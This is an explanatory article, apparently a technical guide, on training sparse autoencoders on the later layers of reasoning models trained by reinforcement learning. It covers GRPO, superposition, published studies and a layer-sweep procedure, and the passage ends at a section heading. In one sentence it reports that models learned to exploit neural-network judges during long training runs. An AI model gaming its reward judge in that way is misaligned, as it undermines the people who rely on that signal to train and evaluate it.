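# Applying sparse autoencoders to the later layers of language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason

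## What reasoning training, later layers and sparse autoencoders are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope to work out what each direction represents. Since early 2025, researchers have applied SAEs to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Many learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and rewards make successful kinds of attempts more likely.

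Researchers want to know what this training has changed inside the model, and whether the SAE's dictionary can show how the model reasons. The later layers, roughly the second half of the model's processing steps, are an obvious place to look because they are where the model turns its computation into the next piece of text.

### Rewarding answers that check out

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program picks one, and the text grows by that token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

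$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model as a rule for choosing tokens, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. The team started with a base model, meaning the model before any training to reason, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem, the model generated 16 responses. Each response contained a reasoning trace, which is one complete chain of thought, followed by an answer in a fixed format. A rule-based checker compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and gave one reward for correctness and another for keeping to the format.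 The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. The team also avoided using neural networks as judges for these problems, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges over long training runs.

After 10,400 training steps of 512 responses each, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces had grown much longer. At one point in the run, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when rechecking its work, though this training included no examples of that.

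The mathematics behind the weight updates is short. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $R(x,y)$, and the policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives it in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that would make response $y$ more likely. The factor before it, the advantage, sets the size and direction of the update. The baseline $b(x)$ estimates how well the model usually does on that problem. Subtracting it from the reward makes the estimated update less noisy without changing its average. As *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also explains, this raises the probability of outputs with above-average reward and lowers the probability of the rest.

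The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward, usually one about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same problem and takes their average reward as the baseline. In the version that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

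$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples 8 responses and 3 are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.48, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77, so the advantages sum to zero over the group. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success affects the weights much more than a common one. If all 8 succeed or all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem gives no reward signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) excludes such problems from its analysis for this reason. Because each response counts only relative to the others in its group, GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than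 other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The full GRPO objective also limits how far training moves the model. It clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, which limits how much a single batch can change the model, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. In the R1-Zero run, this penalty was a loose constraint because it had a small weight and the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

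This signal is coarse, which matters when interpreting the trained model. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, and in this scheme one advantage multiplies the whole sum. The step that solved the problem therefore gets the same multiplier as a needless re-check or an "okay" at the start. The effects on irrelevant tokens may largely cancel over many problems, but this is not guaranteed. The checker also cannot distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* includes a geometry problem on which a model gave the answer, 40, with no working and received the reward. By the arithmetic above, such a fluke has the largest effect on the hardest problems, where correct answers are rare.

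### Imitating traces instead

Distillation is a different way of getting a model to reason, which matters because many SAE studies used distilled models. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated by DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. They did not then train these smaller models with reinforcement learning.

Distillation maximises $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for responses $y$ that another model wrote. This is the same logarithm as in the policy gradient, with the multiplier fixed at 1. Training doesn't use the student's own attempts, so it doesn't penalise the student's own mistakes. A distilled model may write "wait" because the teacher's traces contain the word in similar places, whether or not rechecking the work helps the student. It might still learn to recheck its work effectively, but this isn't guaranteed, and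 a finding about a distilled model doesn't automatically carry over to an RL-trained model, which learned to reason from rewards on its own sampled traces.

DeepSeek-R1's training began with supervised learning on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. A round of reinforcement learning followed, then more supervised training on selected samples and other data, and then a second round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero shows more clearly what reinforcement learning alone does to a base model, because it skipped the supervised stages.

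Guo and colleagues report that early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Reinforcement learning did improve a 32-billion-parameter model, but after more than 10,000 steps it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for a distilled model of the same size. So a researcher in early 2025 who wanted a capable reasoning model small enough to study on modest hardware would quite likely have used a distilled one.

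### The stack of layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of these models are transformers, or close variants. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a way that much interpretability work has adopted. An embedding turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Researchers usually count one block as one layer. Both parts take their input from the vector by a linear projection and add their result back into it. This running vector, one at each token position, is the residual stream. After $L$ layers it is simply a sum:

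$$x^{(L)}=x^{(0)}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a^{(l)}+m^{(l)}\big),\qquad \text{logits}=W_U\,x^{(L)}$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what the attention and the MLP of layer $l$ added. The matrix $W_U$ is the unembedding. It turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. (The formula leaves out the rescaling that real models apply to the stream before each step.)

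Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The MLP works on one position at a time, while attention takes information from the stream at an earlier token and adds it to the stream at the current one.

In a model with 32 layers, the later layers are 17 to 32, and the final layers, the last tenth, are about three. A direction that appears in the stream at layer 28 can influence only four more layers before the unembedding, and part of its effect skips those layers because the sum carries it directly to $W_U$. Multiplying a direction by $W_U$ therefore gives a rough idea of which tokens it favours, and this estimate should be more accurate in later layers. But a late direction may have more to do with picking the next word than with the reasoning behind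 it.

Depth also affects how one step of a chain of thought can influence the next. Attention at a given layer can read earlier positions' residual streams only as they were on reaching that layer. Whatever the model computes in its last layers at one token can therefore reach the lower layers at the next token only through the sampled token, which re-enters the model as an embedding. The written trace thus does carry information between steps, and it is almost the only channel for the output of the last layers, but information from lower layers can also pass through attention without ever appearing in the text.

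### Why single numbers are hard to read

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Examining its coordinates one by one fails because there is no reason to expect a coordinate to be more meaningful than any other direction in the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

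The neurons inside an MLP are different because each applies its own nonlinear function, which makes it a distinct unit. But many respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network that had to compress five numbers into two and then recover all five. When the inputs were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each input was usually zero, it kept all five, representing them as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

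Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so turning on one property makes its neighbours look about 31% active. Adding a small negative offset and then setting negative values to zero removes this false signal, as long as few properties are active at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that overlap far less than the pentagon's arrows. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks.

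*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do, and presents a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. This weakens the claim that single neurons are not useful for explaining a model's computation. The result is less relevant to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, so researchers still have to find the right directions there.

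### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

An SAE is one way of looking for them. It has two steps. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and produces a longer list $f$ with $m$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

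In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $m$ dictionary entries is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on a given activation $x$. The feature adds its decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction, scaled by its strength. The dictionary is much larger than the activation ($m\gg n$) because superposition implies more feature directions than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts the matrices so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ while few features are active at once.

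A toy example with two dimensions and three features shows the steps. Suppose feature 1 stands for doubt about the previous line, feature 2 for multiplication, and feature 3 for an upcoming final answer. Both offsets are zero, and the activation is $x=(2.6,\ 0.8)$.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder row | Row times $x$ | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (doubt) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2.00 | 2 |
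| 2 (multiplication) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 (final answer) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.56 | 0 |

The decoder then gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is the original vector. Neither coordinate alone gives the amounts of doubt and multiplication. The first coordinate, 2.6, is the sum of 2 from doubt and 0.6 from multiplication.

The split depends on the preference for few active features. Strengths of 2.35, 1.75 and 1, with all three features active, would rebuild the same vector equally well. The only reason to choose the version with two is sparsity, which is an assumption about how the model stores information. The assumption fails, for example, if doubt and final answer are both present at strength 1. The activation would then be (0.2, −0.6), and the same encoder would give strengths of 0.65 and 0.20 instead of 1 and 1. Real SAEs make similar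 errors, so a feature is best treated as a guess at a direction the model uses.

### What researchers hope to learn

According to Shu and colleagues, researchers first trained SAEs on small language models in late 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI scaled them up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In March 2025, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) presented an SAE study of a reasoning model in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. In the conference version, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how language models encode reasoning capabilities. Their main model was a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained on R1's output, and their main layer was the 19th, about 60% of the way up.

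*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, also from 2025, came with two SAEs from the interpretability company Goodfire for the full 671-billion-parameter R1, which did go through reinforcement learning. Goodfire presented them as the first public SAEs for what it called a true reasoning model. It also wrote that SAEs have known limitations and don't solve the overall problem of understanding a model's mechanisms.

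Reinforcement learning could change a model in several ways. It might create directions in the residual stream that the base model didn't have. It might keep the existing directions but make some of them active more often, or at different moments. Or it might mostly change which tokens a direction leads to. The more modest possibilities are consistent with DeepSeek's own account. Guo and colleagues note that the base model had already seen a good deal of reasoning text, and they suggest that it could produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones.

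Determining whether features can show how a model reasons is even harder. A feature that becomes active just before the word "wait" might track an internal sign that the last step went wrong, or it might only predict that word.

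## Choosing the model and the layer

Whether such a feature tracks a mistake or only predicts a word may depend on the model and layer it comes from, and published studies have varied widely in both. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a distilled model's activations with and without a chain of thought. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call RISE to search for features of rechecking and changing approach. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) compared nine reasoning models with their base models. The table lists these studies and those mentioned earlier.

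| Study | Model | Training | Layer | Depth | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | RL-trained, with supervised stages | 37 of 61 | 61% | – |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Checkpoints from reinforcement learning | RL-trained | 16 (unconfirmed) | – | – |
| Galichin and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 19 of 32 | 59% | 65,536 |
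| Cheng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 13 of 28 | 46% | 65,536 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | 28 of 28 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-0.5B | RL-trained | 8 of 24 | 33% | 10 |
| | ORZ-1.5B | RL-trained | 4 of 28 | 14% | 10 |
| | ORZ-7B | RL-trained | 20 of 28 | 71% | 10 |
| | ORZ-32B | RL-trained | 27 of 64 | 42% | 15 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | 4 of 28 | 14% | 15 |
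| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 6 of 32 | 19% | 15 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 38 of 48 | 79% | 5 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 27 of 64 | 42% | 15 |
| | QwQ-32B | Supervised, then RL | 27 of 64 | 42% | 10 |

A dash marks a figure that isn't available. The depths are approximate because some studies count layers from zero. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models made by training Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning alone, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

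Among the studies in the table whose SAE depth is known, none trained an SAE on the final layers of an RL-trained model. The only final-layer SAE was trained on a distilled model. The deepest layer chosen in an RL-trained model is layer 20 of 28, in ORZ-7B. Venhoff and colleagues also tried deeper layers, but their sweeps of the ORZ models stopped at about 85% of the depth. Any claim about the last tenth of an RL-trained model is therefore still an extrapolation.

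The studies also chose their layers for different reasons. Cheng and colleagues relied on earlier research, which describes early layers as handling local syntax, middle layers as richest in meaning, and late layers as predicting the next token. Venhoff and colleagues trained SAEs at six layers of each model and scored how well the resulting categories described its reasoning. The best layers ranged from 14% to 79% of the model's depth, with no obvious pattern by model size or type of training. In four of the nine models, the best layer was the first or last of the six, so a layer outside the tested range might have scored better. They also used tiny dictionaries, because they wanted each entry to stand for a whole kind of reasoning step, and a layer that suits 10 broad categories may not suit an SAE with 65,536 narrow features.

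### Which model to study

A researcher who wants to know what reinforcement learning changed in a model needs both the RL-trained model and the base model it started from. The ORZ family provides four such pairs, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run, so Goodfire also released databases of the text that most strongly activates each feature.

Small distilled models are attractive because they perform well. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the distilled Qwen-1.5B model scored 93.4% and ORZ-1.5B scored 58.6%. Part of that gap comes from their base models, since the distilled model's base was mathematics-focused and already scored 66.5%, against 39.1% for the base of ORZ-1.5B. At 32 billion parameters, the gap is only 1.7 percentage points, with 97.5% for the distilled model and 95.8% for ORZ.

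The two kinds of model also write differently, which limits the features available to find. In all four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues found at least one category for rechecking a step or for remarks such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Their categories for the four ORZ models cover things like calculation steps, section headings and recalled formulas, but none is about rechecking. With only 10 or 15 categories, a rare behaviour could easily be missed, and R1-Zero's sudden increase in its use of "wait" shows that reinforcement learning can produce rechecking. Still, anyone planning to study rechecking in an RL-trained model should first count how often that model does it.

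### What the later layers make readable

The residual stream is a running sum, so a late layer holds the result of most of the computation at that position. A feature for "these two results disagree" can't appear before the layers that compare the results. By layer 24 of 28, the model has had 24 attention steps in which to bring in information from earlier text.

The later layers are also where the model determines the next token. After a line of algebra, the next word might be "So" or "Wait". If an internal sign of a problem leads the model to recheck its work, some layer has to turn that sign into a change in the scores of words like "Wait".

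A third advantage is that researchers can read late features through their direct logit effects. A feature with strength $f_i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the stream. If $u_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ for token $v$, the feature's direct effect on that token's score is

$$\Delta_i(v)=f_i\,(d_i\cdot u_v)$$

Suppose a toy stream has two dimensions and three possible tokens, and everything except the feature adds up to (2, −1). The feature has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, so it adds (1.2, 1.6).

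| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score without the feature | Direct effect | Score with the feature | Probability without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | +1.4 | 1.9 | 26% → 63% |
| "So" | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 69% → 34% |
| "Therefore" | (−0.4, 0.3) | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 | 5% → 3% |

For "Wait", the dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and multiplying by the strength of 2 gives 1.4. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. "Wait" gained 1.6 relative to "So", which was enough to make it more likely than "So". "Therefore" became less likely even though the feature had no direct effect on its score.

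Real models divide the stream by a measure of its overall size before the unembedding. If this halves the stream, the feature adds 0.7 to the score of "Wait" instead of 1.4. The same feature therefore has a smaller effect when the rest of the stream is large, and the order of the tokens it favours is more reliable than the size of the effect.

The logit lens applies the same multiplication to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there. Both methods ignore the remaining layers. If a feature is at layer 20 of 28, eight more layers can respond to it, amplify it or cancel it. After layer 28 only the rescaling remains, so in an SAE trained on the last layer's output, a feature's direct logit effect is its entire effect on the next token.

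*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured how often features can be read this way in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, which are not reasoning models. Liu and Deng counted a feature as readable if the ten tokens it favours most were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. One readable feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B favours "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of readable features rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The exact share depends on the cut-offs, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when Liu and Deng moved them.

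Gemma-2 gave a different curve, high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so an early feature that recognises the word "ice" in the input can look as if it predicts "ice" as the next word. Direct logit effects in early layers are easy to misread in models with a shared matrix.

Liu and Deng also removed features and measured the change in the score of the token each one favoured most. At each layer they tested, they paired each of 100 readable features with an unreadable one of the same size at the same position. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the readable features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the unreadable ones. Direct logit effects therefore predict what a readable feature does to the output. But a large minority of features weren't readable even at the last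 layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody has reported the share of readable features for an RL-trained model.

### How well behaviours separate at each depth

Zhang and colleagues provide the most relevant layer-by-layer evidence, though it comes from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on activations taken once per reasoning step and had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) or other. They found the most active features for each label and measured, at each layer, how well those features' decoder directions separated into groups.

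Their measure was the silhouette score. For one point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A point with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$ scores 0.75. A point equally far from both groups scores 0, and a point closer to the wrong group scores below 0.

Scores generally rose with depth, then dipped slightly near the end, except at the last layer. At every depth, reflection and backtracking steps overlapped a good deal and were further from the other steps. Zhang and colleagues also compared steps from responses of under 1,000 tokens with steps from responses of over 8,000. The early layers separated the two groups weakly, and the mid-to-late layers separated them more clearly.

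They take the dip as a sign that mid-to-late layers represent the behaviours most distinctly, and they link it to oversmoothing, in which the vectors at different tokens become too similar. This doesn't explain why the last layer, where they ran their main experiments, is an exception. They also normalised the scores across layers before plotting them, so the curves rank the layers but don't show how well even the best layer separates the behaviours, or whether the dip is large enough to matter.

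The rise with depth may simply reflect the wording of the steps. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with a simple keyword rule, which used words like "Wait" for reflection and "Alternatively" for backtracking, and the two agreed on more than 85% of steps. The labels therefore mostly follow the wording, so layers that prepare the wording would separate these groups well even if the model had no internal representation of having made a mistake.

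*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) shows how misleading a silhouette score can be. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues used rewards to sort solutions into good and bad ones and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A selected subset of features separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79, but all the features together scored 0.005, and an SAE trained without the reward scored 0.01. Most of the separation came from whether the solution was complete. For example, 99% of the good solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A classifier using only word frequencies could also tell the groups apart fairly well.

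The study covers a single model and doesn't compare layers, but its lesson applies to a sweep across layers. If a researcher picks the features that best separate two groups and then scores the separation on the same data, almost any layer will look good. A fair comparison needs fresh traces and a baseline classifier that uses only the text.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the layers

It's natural to assume that reinforcement learning mostly changes the later layers, since they are closest to the output that earns the reward. The mathematics doesn't support this. Let $\ell$ be the log-probability of one sampled token and $m^{(l)}$ what the MLP of layer $l$ added to the stream at the position that produced it. Because the final vector is a sum, the gradient at that position is

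$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m^{(l)}}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x^{(L)}}\,\big(I+J_l\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_l$ collects the effects that pass through the layers above $l$. The identity part is the same at every depth, so the training signal reaches layer 3 as directly as it reaches layer 28. At the last layer $J_l$ is zero.

Lower layers also receive training signals that the last layer doesn't. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, the last layer's output at token 100 affects only the probability of token 101, while layer 10's output at token 100 can affect the probabilities of token 101 and every later token, because later positions can attend to it. Whether the lower layers change more depends on the sizes of all these signals, so it has to be measured.

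*The Weight of Silence* (2026) measured the weight changes from reinforcement learning in a 40-layer chess model. Each layer contributed a broadly similar share of the total change, with a slight rise in the deepest third. The largest single change was in an MLP matrix at layer 19, close to the middle. The changes in two separately trained versions of the model pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 overall and slightly below zero in the last 13 layers.

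This model reasons in internal vectors instead of written text, so it is only loosely comparable to R1. But it shows that the amount of weight change poorly predicts what an SAE will find. The vectors that serve as the model's thoughts were already fixed before reinforcement learning began and didn't change when the weights did.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning was more clearly concentrated, in the middle and late layers, in models that reason about images. The researchers traced the effect by merging regions of layers from different versions of a model. They then repeated the training with some layers frozen. Freezing the late layers made the results substantially worse, while freezing the early ones gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of weights because it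 tests whether the improvement needs those layers to change. But image models may rely on later layers for reasons specific to images, such as having to process the picture first.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads (the separate units in a layer's attention part) that matter for a reasoning task after training but not before. In distilled Qwen models, most of these new heads were in early-to-middle layers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written reasoning traces produced new heads mostly in middle-to-late layers, but the same procedure on a small Llama model put them in early-to-middle layers. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1-Zero, produced only a few new heads. These came and went as the reward rose and fell, and they overlapped little with the heads from fine-tuning.

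These results are a reason not to reuse a layer chosen for a distilled model in an RL-trained one. They are weaker evidence of what the new heads do. Switching off these heads lowered the distilled 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, or about one problem out of 30, but raised the 7B model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

The position in the text may matter as much as the layer. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. They trained simple classifiers to tell early checkpoints from late ones by their activations. The classifiers scored 0.93 at the final answer token (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but close to chance on the reasoning steps. Classifiers that detected planted mistakes were about as accurate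 at the end of training as at the start. In this small model, an SAE trained only on the reasoning steps could miss most of what reinforcement learning changed, whatever its layer.

### What the middle layers offer

If late features mostly predict words, the middle layers may be a better place to look for reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely features follow particular tokens. For each feature, they took the 30 tokens on which it was most active and calculated the share of its total activation that fell on them, called the token-concentration ratio. If a feature's activations add up to 500 over a set of texts, and 450 of that falls on its top 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.9 and the feature is probably closely tied to those tokens. They also calculated the entropy of each feature's activation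 over all tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread more evenly.

On detailed solutions to hard mathematics problems, features in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in early or late layers. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends in other models. Gemma-3-4B-Instruct is a general instruction-following model, so the pattern needs checking in a model trained by RL to reason.

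The concentration ratio can also miss a feature's connection to a word, because it records the token at which the feature is active, while a late feature is often more closely related to the next token. For example, a feature that predicts "Wait" might be active at full stops, line breaks and equals signs. Its direct logit effect would reveal the connection to "Wait" but its concentration ratio wouldn't, so it makes sense to use both measures. Even a feature with no strong ties to words may not represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested features that had passed a check for dependence on particular tokens, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

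Evidence about which layers most influence behaviour also favours the middle. To make base models behave like reasoning models, Venhoff and colleagues added learned directions at about 37% of the depth (around layer 24 of 64), because earlier work had found this depth the most effective for changing behaviour. In several models, they used quite different layers for the SAEs used to identify the kind of step the reasoning model is taking, so the best layer for detecting a behaviour may not be the best one for causing it.

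Liu and Deng suggest a mechanism in which a feature at one layer can change what the next layer attends to from that position, and how strongly later positions attend to it. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, features were most strongly related to attention in the middle layers. A feature that acts through attention might control which earlier result the model retrieves without favouring any recognisable word, so a search based on direct logit effects would miss it.

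### How a late state reaches the rest of the trace

Reasoning takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, but an SAE is applied to activations from one layer at one position, so what it can reveal depends on how information moves between positions. Attention in each layer reads the output of the previous layer. The residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $x_t^{(l)}$, can therefore influence $x_s^{(k)}$ at a later position $s$ only if $k>l$, unless the influence goes through a sampled token.

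If a state first appears after layer 10 of a 28-layer model, all later positions can attend to it in the remaining 18 layers. If it first appears after layer 24, they can attend to it in only four. If it first appears after layer 28, it can affect later positions only through the sampled token.

Each generated token carries little information about what the last layers computed. A choice among 150,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, and much less when the next word is easy to predict, while the residual stream of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has 1,536 numbers at each position. If the last layers represent a detailed judgement about why a step is wrong, the word "Wait" conveys very little of it. The model has to work out the rest again from the text and from what the lower layers computed at earlier positions.

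A late-layer SAE at one position therefore shows what the model has gathered there and what it is about to write, but not everything the model could still use. An intermediate result may stay in the middle layers at a position twenty tokens back until a later position retrieves it. A feature for that result may be inactive in the late layers at the current position only because the next token doesn't depend on that result. To follow a line of reasoning, a researcher has to record features at many positions, preferably in both a middle and a late layer.

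The argument also leads to a test for the feature that becomes active just before "wait", which is to remove the feature but force the model to write "Wait" anyway. If the feature comes from the last layer's output, removing it can't change the rest of the trace, apart from the randomness of sampling, because that output affects later tokens only through the choice of the next token, which is now fixed. If it comes from a middle layer, the recheck that follows might become worse or disappear, which would suggest that the feature carried more than the choice of word. Likewise, when Zhang and colleagues altered the last layer's output in their distilled model, they could affect its later reasoning only by changing which tokens it wrote.

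### Sweeping the layers

The evidence doesn't show that one layer is best for every purpose, and much of it comes from models that weren't trained with reinforcement learning to reason. It is safest to measure several layers of the chosen model on a small scale before training a large SAE. The following procedure combines the checks above.

1. **Fix the question and the measure first.** A study of why the model writes "Wait" needs a layer where the competing words begin to separate. A study of how the model stores an intermediate result needs one that later positions can still read. Choosing the measure after seeing the scores makes it too easy to find a layer that looks good.

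2. **Spread the layers over the whole depth and include the end.** For a 28-layer model, layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 match the grid that Venhoff and colleagues used for ORZ-7B. Adding 26, 27 and 28 covers the gap in the published work and would show whether the dip near the end also occurs in an RL-trained model.

3. **Measure where training changed the model.** Run the base model and the RL-trained model on the same traces and compare their activations. A change at layer 5 remains in the sum at every layer above it, so a large difference at layer 28 doesn't mean that layer 28 changed. To locate the source, give both versions of each layer the same input and compare what they add to the stream. Do this separately for reasoning steps and for the final answer.

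4. **Use the logit lens before training anything.** Take a few hundred positions where the model wrote "Wait" and a similar number where it wrote "So" after the same kind of step. Record the difference between the two scores at each layer. If the two sets of positions first separate at layer 18, an SAE at layer 27 will mostly show the result of something that happened earlier.

5. **Train a small SAE at each layer under the same conditions.** Keep the traces, the dictionary size and the average number of active features (L0) the same, or differences between the SAEs will look like differences between the layers. Then compare the share of features with readable direct logit effects, the token-concentration ratios, and the separation of labelled behaviours on traces that played no part in training or selection. Report the raw silhouette scores, with the accuracy of a text-only classifier next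 to them. Direct logit effects will tend to favour late layers, so they shouldn't settle the choice on their own.

6. **Check the best candidates by intervention.** Remove a few features at each candidate layer and see whether the behaviour changes more than it does after removing other features of similar strength. Repeat the small SAEs with a different random seed to learn how much the scores vary by chance.

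If the best layer is the first or last one tried, the sweep should extend further in that direction if possible. If the difference between two layers' scores is no larger than the variation between seeds, the earlier layer is better for studying what later reasoning depends on, and the later layer is better for studying how the model picks its next word.

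## Collecting the activations

The text used to produce activations affects which features an SAE can find. *Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching* found that changing the training text altered the learned features more than changing the random seed did.

Collecting activations means running text through the model and recording the residual stream at the chosen layer. The text can be a trace the model wrote earlier. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so running the trace through the model again gives the same activations it produced while writing, apart from rounding. This works only if the same prompt and formatting come before the trace.

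### Whose text to use

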